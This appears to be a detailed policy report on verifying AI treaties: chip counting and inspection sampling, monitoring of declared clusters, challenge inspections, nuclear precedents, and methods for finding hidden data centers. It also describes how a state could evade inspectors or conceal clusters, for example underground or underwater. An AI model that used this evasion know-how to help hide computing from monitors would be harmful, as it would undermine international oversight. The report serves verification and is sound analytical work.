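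The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass the measures within days. In 2025, however, Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove a similar chip measure from that year's defence bill. If the one-year deadline in the March version survives and the president signs the bill in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. The law's effect would then depend largely on which methods the department accepts, and it may change little if an attestation is enough.

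### Chips that a rival makes itself

None of this applies to chips that a rival state designs and makes for itself. Congress can order Nvidia to store keys in its chips because Nvidia is an American company, but it cannot order Huawei to do so, and Huawei has no reason to let an American landmark locate its chips. ChinaTalk estimates Chinese production at about 900,000 H100e, enough for nine clusters of 100,000 H100e whose chips would never answer a challenge.

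Even chips made outside China can escape control. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC in Taiwan. American export rules covered those chips, but Huawei had designed them, so requiring American designers to include a location mechanism would not have affected them.

A treaty could require every country to build location checks into its chips. The physics would work equally well for a Huawei chip, but the keys would be harder to trust, because a government that controlled the factory could keep copies of them or leave some chips off the list. Foreign inspectors would need access to the factory when the keys were installed, and a landmark near enough to each declared site to give a useful limit on where the chips could be. For the chips China has already made, the inspectors would have to rely on China's declaration.

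## Inspecting and monitoring a declared cluster

Suppose a state declares a site with 100,000 B300 chips in about 1,390 racks, and a treaty allows foreign inspectors to check the declaration. The inspectors have to confirm that 100,000 working B300s are there, and then make sure none leave unnoticed.

### The declaration and the first count

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of such a treaty. The treaty would ban large training runs and require every party to register its clusters within 120 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Parties would update it at least every 90 days.

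Inspectors need this list before they arrive. IAPS describes an inspection procedure for exported chips that would also suit a treaty. The operator sends its inventory, a map of the racks, its shipping records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors in advance. On site, the inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory, test whether the equipment works, and examine the labels for signs of tampering. They also check the identity of these staff. In the Supermicro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

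Since anyone can copy a label, IAPS suggests using serial numbers as a first screen and then having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its secret key.

Checking the listed chips would never reveal a rack that the operator left off the list, so inspectors should also pick random positions on the floor plan and see whether the chips there are listed. Inspectors can also check power use. The declared chips need about 214 MW of IT power, so if the computers regularly drew 250 MW, the operator would have to explain a difference large enough to power 17,000 more B300s.

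### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip to detect a large loss. If a fraction *p* of the declared chips are missing or fake, a single random check fails to find one with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* checks all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspectors need

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

If 1% of the chips are missing, about 300 checks are enough. The table gives rounded figures for a site with 100,000 chips, assuming that inspectors never check the same chip twice.

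| Missing or fake chips | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 29 | 44 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 298 | 458 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,950 | 4,500 |
| 10 (0.01%) | 25,900 | 36,900 |
| 1 (0.001%) | 95,000 | 99,000 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. About 300 checks would also detect a 1% loss among a million chips, but that loss would be 10,000 chips.

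At five minutes per check, one team could check 298 chips in about 25 hours and 2,950 chips in about six working weeks. If inspectors recognised only half of the fakes they examined, they would need twice as many checks.

Whether a 1% loss is tolerable depends on what the missing chips could do. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100e could reach this limit in about 12 days. A thousand missing B300s are equivalent to 2,500 H100e and could reach it in less than five days. A hundred would need about seven weeks. Inspectors who checked 300 chips every three months would therefore be likely to miss a dangerous loss of 100 chips, and might not discover a loss of 1,000 until long after the banned run had ended.

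The draft sets a threshold of 16 H100e and also limits total memory to that of 16 H100s. Five B300s exceed the memory limit. To have a 95% chance of detecting five missing chips, inspectors would have to check about 45,000 chips, nearly half of those at the site.

Repeated inspections help if the missing chips are not returned. One sample of 300 chips has a 26% chance of detecting the loss of 100 chips, but 12 monthly samples of that size would have a 97% chance.

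### What random choice requires of the host

These figures assume that every chip is equally likely to be checked and that the host can't predict which ones the inspectors will choose. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a suitable procedure, in which inspectors request randomly chosen chips by identifier and the operator provides access to them. Baker recommends making many of these visits at short notice and at random times.

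The operator has to finalize its list of chips before the inspectors draw the sample, then show them each sampled chip before it would have time to bring one in from elsewhere. It also has to give them access to every rack. If it could exempt 14 racks, about 1% of the site, it could list all of the missing chips as being in those racks, and no number of checks elsewhere would find them.

Checking whole racks would save inspectors time, but it could easily miss a loss concentrated in a few racks. Five racks hold 360 chips, more than the sample size in the table for a 1% loss. But if all the missing chips belong in 14 racks, a random choice of five racks would include at least one of those 14 only about 5% of the time. A sample of 300 chips chosen individually would be spread over about 270 racks, so the inspectors would have to visit much of the building.

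Removing hundreds of trays could also interrupt a training run. Inspectors would probably check most of the sample electronically while the chips were running, and open a smaller number of racks to confirm that the chips responding were the ones in those racks.

### Between visits

A sample shows only what was at the site that day. Scher and Thiergart say that if routine visits are too infrequent to catch chips being moved, inspectors may also need security cameras and control of the site's perimeter. Nuclear inspectors already work this way. In an undated passage quoted by Scher and colleagues, the IAEA says it has over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

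Each IAEA seal has a unique identifier and shows whether anyone has opened it. Seals work best on containers that nobody needs to open, which makes them less suitable for a running cluster. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. At that rate, technicians at a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, more than one a day. They would also open racks to repair cables and other parts. Seals would be more useful on spare chips, switched-off racks and crates in transit.

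Cameras can monitor the racks that technicians need to open. IAPS recommends cameras with a built-in cryptographic certificate, so that inspectors know which device recorded the footage. Each camera should be in view of at least one other, so that any tampering is filmed. The host might still try to replace the live footage with AI-generated footage. Laser scanners around the equipment would make this harder, because the host would have to deceive two kinds of sensor at once. IAPS notes that IAEA-grade cameras are not sold commercially, and it could not confirm that the best alternative it found records the time and place of its footage.

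Inspectors can also monitor the exits. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. Without entering the factory, they could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. At a cluster, guards would almost certainly notice the removal of all 1,390 racks, which weigh nearly two tonnes each and would fill about 140 lorries with a capacity of 20 tonnes. But a smaller number of chips is much easier to carry out than a missile. 100 B300s come in 25 trays, which fit in a van, so inspectors would have to search even small vehicles.

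The site's records also have to keep up with repairs. The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice of planned transfers and let inspectors observe them. That is practical for a delivery of new racks, but an operator can't give two weeks' notice that a chip will fail. At the replacement rate above, technicians would replace about 110 chips between quarterly updates of the register. Just before an update, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 28% chance of including a legitimate replacement not yet in the register. A daily repair log would prevent most of these false alarms.

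Failed chips need particular care because the easiest way to explain a missing chip is to say that it broke. The draft would count broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials certified their destruction, and would forbid the sale of their parts without permission. An operator could keep failed chips in a sealed store and let inspectors watch about 110 being destroyed at each quarterly visit. The job would be much larger when the operator replaced the whole cluster and had 100,000 old chips to destroy or transfer.

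IAPS also suggests a way to check individual chips without a visit. An official would ask the owner to send particular chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within a day or two, too soon for the owner to bring them back from another country. IAPS expects this to add little to the work of routine replacement. That is probably true if officials request a few chips from each of many owners, but 300 chips from this site would be two thirds of the number it normally replaces in a year.

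### What the main proposals ask for

Of the eight proposals for AI treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections, and five include tamper-proof cameras. The proposals agree more on the need for inspectors than on which clusters to cover or how much inspectors should learn about the computing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that owners declare their large clusters and what they use them for. It also proposes six largely independent ways of checking, so that a state would have to defeat all six to cheat safely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses several possible agreements. According to IAPS's summary, it makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions to make its conclusions more robust.

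| Proposal | Clusters covered | Main checks at declared sites |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Depends on the agreement | Chip identifiers, activity logs, total computing power and signs of tampering |
| Scher and Thiergart | Depends on the agreement, but perhaps sites with a few thousand chips | A registry and random-sample counts, with cameras and perimeter controls if needed |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips in use for months | Security features in chips, network taps, sensors, interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence |
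| Harack and colleagues | Depends on the agreement | Inspectors, cameras, challenge inspections and a chip registry |
| Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100e, or more memory than 16 H100s | Continuous on-site monitoring, a register, supervised transfers and destruction |

The draft by Scher and colleagues has by far the lowest threshold, at 16 H100s. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals would spend, and would need two years to reach the banned amount of training. The draft limits total memory as well as speed, which matters for chips such as the H20, which has more memory than an H100 (96 GB). It would take 107 H20s to exceed the limit on speed, but only 14 to exceed the one on memory.

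Such a low threshold would cover many clusters, so the draft would consolidate the chips into a manageable number of monitored sites. Large data centers could stay where they are. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100e would move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Koopmanschap and Barten list consolidation as a feature of the draft alone, though Scher and Thiergart also say it could simplify monitoring.

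The schedule for consolidation is inconsistent. The treaty text gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but an appendix allows two years to register those of 16 to 100 H100e. The longer period seems more realistic, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters of that size to be difficult to find, although they consider a cluster of 100,000 H100e easy to find.

### Challenge inspections

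Routine visits cover declared sites, but inspectors also need a way to act on a tip that chips are somewhere else or that something is hidden at a declared site. Under the draft treaty, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each state would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

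The United States and China could each block these inspections on their own territory, which is a serious weakness. They would be the first members of the Executive Council, which would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, avoids this problem because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how well one would work against a state that resisted.

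### Nuclear inspections and New START

The IAEA's record shows that inspectors can catch false declarations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the agency found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and uncovered undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s. Scher and colleagues note that the agency had help from intelligence that member states gave it, including satellite images. Detection did not stop North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

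Iraq is the main example of failure. Before 1991, the IAEA focused on routine inspections of particular facilities, which IAPS says contributed to its failure to notice Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency has since planned its inspections around everything it knows about a state. Inspectors could likewise count the chips accurately at every declared cluster and still learn little about undeclared ones.

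New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, is a closer parallel because its inspectors counted individual objects that satellites could not see. Wasil and colleagues explain that inspectors confirmed the number of warheads on deployed missiles, counted nuclear weapons on bombers, and verified that the other side had converted or eliminated weapon systems. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, and the two sides completed more than 300 between 2011 and 2020, so each could regularly check the other's declarations against real missiles.

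The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia formally barred them in August 2022. The following January, the US State Department reported that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections. It also said it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2022. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

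The United States still had its satellites during those years, but could not use them to count the warheads inside a missile. A state that lost access to a data center could similarly see the cooling equipment but not the chips. It would probably lose confidence sooner, because operators can replace chips within months, while missiles stay in service for decades.

### Secrets, cost and refused access

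States and companies may object that inspectors would learn their secrets, but this objection is fairly weak for a simple count of chips. Baker and colleagues argue that knowing who owns a cluster is much less useful to a rival than having the models and code on it. A list of sites could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were despite the same risk.

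A visit can reveal more than a list, because an inspector might notice how the operator has arranged its network or cooling. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes inspecting only the largest clusters and limiting visits to randomly chosen racks, where inspectors would look for tampering with the monitoring equipment. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let both the inspected state and the state requesting a challenge inspection approve the inspectors.

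Military data centers are harder to accommodate. The draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. This might persuade armed forces to accept the treaty, but it would also give a state that wanted to cheat a reason to call its site sensitive. One answer would be to accept weaker checks on what military chips compute but still require a full count of the chips.

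Ansari considers physical inspections feasible now but labour-intensive. Their cost is a smaller problem at large sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Ten resident inspectors, at an assumed $300,000 each, would cost $3 million a year, or 0.04% of the $8.1 billion cost of 100,000 B300s and their site. For a cluster of 16 H100s, one resident inspector would cost more than half the price of the chips every year. A treaty with a low threshold therefore has to consolidate small clusters or rely mostly on remote checks.

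Refusal of access is the most serious objection, and it has no technical solution. Soviet opposition to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and the IAEA did not have its model inspection agreement until 13 years after its founding. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that a state has violated the agreement if it refuses to cooperate. But when Russia refused inspections under New START, the United States could declare the refusal a violation, though doing so neither revealed how many warheads Russia had nor restored the inspections. The draft treaty would allow sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on AI facilities, but a government might hesitate to order a strike because inspectors were refused entry.

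### What the chips are computing

Even a perfect count shows only where the chips are, not whether they are being used to exceed the draft's training limit. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100e could exceed that limit in under three hours, and 100,000 B300s in little more than an hour.

Several checks could help show what the chips are doing. Inspectors could read activity logs from the chips, measure power use, or tap the network between them. They could also rerun part of the declared work on a cluster that both sides trust and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could still run finished models but not efficiently train a large one together. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers could also help, and they need no new technology.

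Many of the technical checks are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, states could evade checks based on chips, network taps and sensors. If inspectors can't establish what a cluster is doing, the draft treaty would require its owner to switch the chips off, which is much easier for inspectors to confirm.

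## Looking for a cluster that a state is hiding

Inspectors can count chips only at sites they know about. A state that wanted to break an agreement would probably train its models at a site it had disguised and not declared. Concealment weakens most of the methods that work on commercial data centers, though researchers disagree about how much.

### How far the researchers disagree

Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centers easily. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site even as large as 100,000 H100 equivalents, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each.

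Much of this disagreement is about size. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, while 100,000 H100s in one place need 140 MW of IT power, which Scher and Thiergart call "a large and likely detectable quantity." They therefore nearly agree with Hendrycks and colleagues about the biggest sites.

The rest of the gap depends mostly on how hard the state tries to hide the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as effective at finding an unconcealed cluster of 100,000 H100e, but only partly effective if a state is actively concealing it. They expect all three to fail against an actively concealed cluster of 10,000 H100e. These ratings are judgements, since nobody has published a test against a site that a government was disguising, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe active concealment as under-investigated.

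There is still disagreement about whether a searcher could find a single site of 100,000 H100e run by a capable and determined state. The case that a searcher could will get harder to make as newer chips need less electricity for the same computing power. With Nvidia's Rubin chips, such a site already needs only about 41 MW, seven times as much as one of Scher and Thiergart's small sites.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, comes with an estimate of how much AI computing power China could hide. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, and both governments were competent, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the corresponding estimate that monitors could track down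 98.5% of existing chips.

These small percentages amount to many chips. If the world has about 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, the interval runs from 52,000 to 728,000 H100e. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would be near the bottom of that range. The estimate is a modelled judgement, and AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions and that it remains substantially uncertain.

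Critics of Hendrycks and colleagues also object that deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can see each other's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that both countries are likely to fail at this, either by missing an important advance or by mistaking normal activity for a threat. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, likewise contrasts the "limited visibility" of AI projects with nuclear weapons. Both objections are mainly about what a rival is doing with its computers. A satellite could find a 140 MW building without showing what the computers inside are doing, so the objections could be right even if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about finding large sites.

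### Traces at each stage

A hidden cluster has to pass through several stages before it trains anything, and different observers are in a position to notice each one.

| Stage | Signs | Who could notice | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining chips | Gaps in sales records, false buyers, unusual shipments | Chipmakers, customs officers, exporting governments | A state's own factories may report to nobody else |
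| Construction | Earthworks, cranes, new cooling equipment and power lines | Satellites, contractors, residents | A converted factory needs little outside work |
| Power supply | Orders for transformers and generators, a new substation, a steady load | Equipment makers, utilities, satellites | The host state controls the utility's records |
| Operation | Heat, noise, electricity use | Thermal satellites, nearby sensors, hackers | Many factories give off the same signs |
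| Maintenance | Spare parts, visiting technicians, failed hardware leaving | Suppliers, freight companies, informants | The traffic looks ordinary at most sites |
| Staff | Engineers who change jobs or stop publishing | Colleagues, recruiters, intelligence services | Few people know the whole project |

The first row covers chips. So many chips are unaccounted for that their number sets only a loose upper limit on what a state could have hidden. A monitor who could count chips perfectly would hardly need the other rows.

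Sales of the other equipment that the chips need could also reveal a hidden cluster. Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs data to follow the key components of large AI sites, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes monitoring purchases of the equipment used to build and run data centers. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers will "lengthen mysteriously" as China quietly diverts components for its own use. Longer delays would be weak evidence of a hidden cluster, because delivery times were already long and China could just as well be using the transformers at known data centers. An order from an unknown company for enough transformers to supply 170 MW would be a much better lead.

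A site can also get power from off the grid, so a normal-looking grid doesn't prove that the site has none. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each with an electrical output in the tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They think it would be difficult but feasible for a state to covertly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for a training run spread over several sites.

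Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because running chips produce so much heat. A state can't prevent this, but heat alone does not identify an AI site, and a state that chose its site carefully would have another explanation ready. Koopmanschap and Barten are also cautious about intercepted signals and ground sensors, since both rely on traces that a state can suppress.

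A monitor who missed a cluster's construction would still have years to notice parts and people arriving, because maintenance continues for as long as the cluster runs.

### Disguised and underground sites

The three kinds of hidden site that researchers discuss most differ in when a searcher has the best chance.

| | Disguised industrial building | Underground site | Underwater site |
|---|---|---|---|
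| Best time to look | When cooling and power equipment arrives | During excavation | When ships lay cables and lower the pods |
| Visible in operation | Cooling equipment, heat, power lines | Warm air or water at the outlets, power lines, traffic at the entrances | Almost nothing from above |
| Visible in maintenance | Ordinary deliveries | Deliveries through a few entrances | Ships returning to the same spot |
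| Easily confused with | Factories, crypto mines, ordinary data centers | Mines, road tunnels, military bunkers | Wind farms, pumping stations, undersea cables |

Teague and colleagues think an ordinary industrial building would be the easiest of these for a state to use, because its equipment can come in ordinary shipments and nobody is surprised to see workers there. But a real factory has to make something, and a searcher can look for signs of that. Suppose a site draws 140 MW and its owner says it is an aluminium smelter. Smelting takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so the plant should produce about 240 tonnes a day and receive nearly twice that weight of alumina, its raw material. If a month of images shows hardly any trains or lorries, the owner's claim is probably false. The test is only useful if an analyst already suspects the building, and it doesn't work for a business that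 ships nothing heavy.

A hidden cluster is hardest to find inside an existing data center. Hundreds of data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity, and all of them need power lines and chillers, so these don't reveal undeclared chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that such chips could sit in plain view among declared servers, in areas supposed to contain none, or in secret rooms, and that a host might move them during a visit. Inspectors would have to count the chips in the server rooms and also search areas where they were told there were none. Satellites could help by showing undeclared construction. If a state barred inspectors from its ordinary data centers, any search would have a large gap.

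Rock hides the chips and cooling equipment at an underground site, but the heat still has to come out. Removing 140 MW with water that warms by 10°C would take about 3.3 cubic metres of water a second, enough to make a noticeable warm stream where it enters a river. Removing it with air that warms by 15°C would take about 7,700 cubic metres of air a second, which would need very large vents. With Rubins, the water needed would fall to about one cubic metre a second.

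Digging an underground site also produces spoil. Koopmanschap and Barten give an area of 2,000 square metres for a site with 10,000 H100e. At that density, 100,000 H100e would occupy 20,000 square metres, and a hall six metres high would mean removing 120,000 cubic metres of solid rock. Rock takes up about 50% more space once broken, so the spoil would fill about 12,000 lorries carrying 15 cubic metres each. Analysts can easily see spoil heaps, but mines and railway tunnels produce them too, and a disused mine may need little new digging. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway, an openly commercial site, occupies a former olivine mine and takes its cooling water from a fjord.

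There is little evidence on how much time or money building underground adds, though it is often assumed to be slow and expensive. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites much easier to maintain than underwater ones, but give no figure for the extra time or money. A rough budget suggests that the extra cost would not stop a state. At Epoch AI's standard costs, a 140 MW cluster costs $5.3 billion, of which $1.7 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. If going underground doubled that part, the total would rise by about a third, to $7 billion. If it multiplied that part by five, the total would be about $12 billion.

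Construction time may matter more. Iran resumed building its enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain, in 2006 and began enriching there at the end of 2011, more than five years later. One nuclear plant built under sanctions is a poor basis for predicting how long a data center would take, and the plant's exposure in 2009 may have affected its schedule. But if a state diverted chips before an agreement and then needed several years to dig, the chips would age in storage while it dug.

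### The underwater study

Teague and colleagues asked whether a state could hide a training run on 100,000 H100e under the sea. Microsoft kept a steel capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. The capsule drew 240 kW and had no GPUs. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial server capsules off Hainan. The cluster in the study would draw 150 to 200 MW, more than 600 times as much as Microsoft's capsule. It would consist of 75 to 100 pods of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. No independently verified underwater pod has reached 2 MW.

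Power and cooling would be manageable, since undersea cables already carry gigawatts and cold water is plentiful. Repairs are the main obstacle. Fewer than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's undersea capsule failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the capsule was full of dry nitrogen and nobody could knock a cable loose. But a large training run also depends on optical links, which nitrogen does not protect in the same way. With current designs, an operator has to raise a whole pod to repair one part. Each pod would hold 1,000 to 1,300 H100s, so every retrieval would take about 1% of the cluster out of service. Alternatively, the operator could install many spare links and chips and leave broken ones in place. Teague and colleagues think only a state with ample resources could accept the cost and delay, and only if concealment mattered more to it than efficiency.

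They then estimate whether a monitor could detect the running cluster by its heat. A current carries the warmth away, so the rise in water temperature is roughly

Temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

If a 200 MW cluster is 100 metres wide and its heat mixes through 10 metres of water, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the temperature rise to 0.3°C. Coastal currents are usually faster than this, and the sea's surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in its steadier regions. In a calm lake, 150 MW would warm the water by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer when only the top layer mixes. Thermal images are therefore useful for checking lakes and sheltered inlets but probably not the open coast.

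The limits of existing satellites make this harder. Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 metres wide, about the size of the whole cluster, and HotSat-2's sharper camera works in a band poorly suited to measuring absolute sea temperature. Satellites have tracked the warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for 100 km, but that plant generates about 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface in one place. The study may slightly understate the chance of detecting a cluster at a spot that monitors already suspect. Averaging many images could reveal a warm patch that stays in place, even if it is too faint to see in any single image, though tides would blur it and clouds would make many of the images unusable.

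Sound travels better, and the transformers in the pods would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues put the combined noise at 127 to 147 decibels on the underwater scale, measured at one metre, which is less than their figure for a single offshore wind turbine. In shallow water the sound loses about 15 decibels with each tenfold increase in distance, and a sensor needs about 75 decibels to detect it, which gives a range of 3 to 60 km. Because the seabed absorbs more sound than this formula allows for, Teague and colleagues' final estimate is 5 to 20 km.

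At that range the sensors would have to be inside the host's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from shore. The US Navy's long-range listening network would not help much, because it relies on a deep-water channel that sound from a shallow coastal site does not enter. Covering China's mainland coast of about 18,000 km would take at least 450 sensors with a range of 20 km, or 1,800 with a range of 5 km. The sonobuoys the study considers, which are floating microphones dropped from ships or aircraft, last up to eight hours, so permanent monitoring would need another type of sensor.

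A hum would also be weak evidence of a data center, because ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same tone. To confirm one, a monitor would probably have to send an underwater drone to map the seabed with sonar. A drone could cover the few hectares quickly, but an alert host could hear it. Teague and colleagues therefore think that a treaty should explicitly provide for such surveys, and that a state that refused them would attract suspicion.

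Neither cameras nor radar can detect pods 30 to 35 metres down. Synthetic-aperture radar, which makes images from reflected microwaves and works at night and through cloud, gets almost no echo from submerged objects. But it can detect ships, including those that have switched off the transponders that broadcast their position, so the best times to look are during construction and maintenance, when ships would be at the site. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables a cluster needs. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes the same skill as building large pressure-resistant pods, and analysts can watch the shipyards by satellite. If a cable ship spent weeks off a coast where no wind farm or power link was planned, analysts would have good reason to investigate.

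This monitoring would miss a cable laid before an agreement began, or one laid under cover of a normal commercial project. Mass production could also spread pod-building to many more yards. Even so, repair ships would probably have to keep returning to the site. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is less likely to choose the sea than a mine or a factory building. A finished underwater site might be the hardest of the three to detect, but its construction would be conspicuous, and the state could hardly repair the cluster once it was running.

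### Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar

Governments have hunted for secret industrial sites before, and the best-known cases are nuclear. Iran began building a large enrichment plant at Natanz around 2000 or 2001, with its main halls below ground. An Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed the site in August 2002 and described it as a nuclear fuel production plant. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used commercial satellite images to identify it as an enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003, before any centrifuges there had begun enriching uranium.

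Fordow took longer to become public. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran had told the IAEA that it was building a second plant. American officials said they had been watching the site for several years. The IAEA later reviewed commercial satellite images and found construction from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. Those images existed before the announcement, but a tunnel on a military base could have had many purposes. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, and none were running when it was revealed.

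Workers began building a reactor with North Korean help at Al Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria, in about 2001. American intelligence officials said in April 2008 that they had suspected nuclear cooperation between the two countries for years and had found a large building in satellite images, but could not tell from the outside what it was for. It had no cooling tower, since pipes were to bring water from the Euphrates, and Syria had altered its outline to make it look less like the North Korean reactor it copied. Photographs taken inside, which reached the Americans in spring 2007, showed that it was a reactor. Israel bombed it that September, shortly before it could have started operating.

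These cases suggest that even a careful state finds it hard to keep a large building project secret for many years, and that satellites are most useful when someone has told the analysts where to look or what they are looking at. The cases are weaker evidence of how likely a search is to succeed, because all three sites were found and any that stayed hidden can't be counted. Iraq's programme before 1991 shows that inspectors can miss a great deal.

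A hidden data center is easier to find than a hidden nuclear plant in some ways and harder in others. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs far more electricity than 3,000 centrifuges do. By common estimates, the Al Kibar reactor would have produced around 25 MW of heat, less than a cluster of Rubins equivalent to 100,000 H100s. But the nuclear sites took years to build, while xAI turned a factory into a working cluster in about four months. A hidden data center can also resemble thousands of legitimate ones, and it may leave less evidence behind than nuclear work does. IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium at Al Kibar in 2008, after Syria had cleared away the ruins and put up a new building. If a state removed its racks before inspectors arrived, the inspectors would find an empty hall with a large power supply.

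### People who know

Insiders could reveal what a building is used for, which images don't show. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include whistleblower protection and four include interviews or human intelligence. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective because these methods have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim.

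A monitor can expect more from insiders when more people know the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who understands the project has a 0.1% chance each year of telling a foreign government. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one tells is 39% in a year and 78% in three years. If only 50 know, it is 5% in a year and 14% in three. Builders, electricians and drivers may be numerous, but most would believe they were working on an ordinary data center. The engineers who run the training would know its real purpose, but they are fewer and easier for the state to watch. Whistleblowers in an authoritarian country also risk far more than their jobs, so a program that offers them protection must be able to get them and their families out of the country.

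Two of the eight proposals would monitor where AI researchers work. This also has a nuclear precedent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Such silence can suggest that a project exists, but not where it is. It would be weaker evidence in AI, where companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons. Scher and Thiergart also warn that tracking researchers raises privacy and sovereignty concerns.

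Informants can be wrong or dishonest. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, whose account of mobile biological weapons laboratories was false. An accusation about a hidden cluster would need support from evidence the informant could not invent, such as power equipment at the reported site or serial numbers that match missing chips.

AI Futures Project wants researchers to speed up work on lie detectors and on AI auditors that could search private records without revealing them. A reliable lie detector would make hidden clusters far easier to detect, because officials could be asked directly whether their government had one. Polygraphs are not nearly reliable enough for that.

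### Combining imperfect methods

No method here would be enough alone, but several weak ones can add up over the years. In the example below, a rival looks for one hidden cluster in five ways. All the percentages are invented. The last two columns assume the state is equally likely to be good or bad at hiding.

| Method | Average chance of detection per year | If the state hides badly | If the state hides well |
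|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead images | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| Insiders | 15% | 27% | 3% |
| Chip records | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| Power and equipment orders | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| Hacking and intercepted messages | 10% | 18% | 2% |
| At least one of the five | 50% | 74% | 12% |

If the methods fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the cluster in one year is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 50%. The chance that they all miss it for five years is that figure to the fifth power, or about 3%.

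But the methods may well fail together, because a government that disciplines its staff, buys through front companies and builds inside an existing factory weakens all five. Both calculations use the same average for each method, but their results diverge over time.

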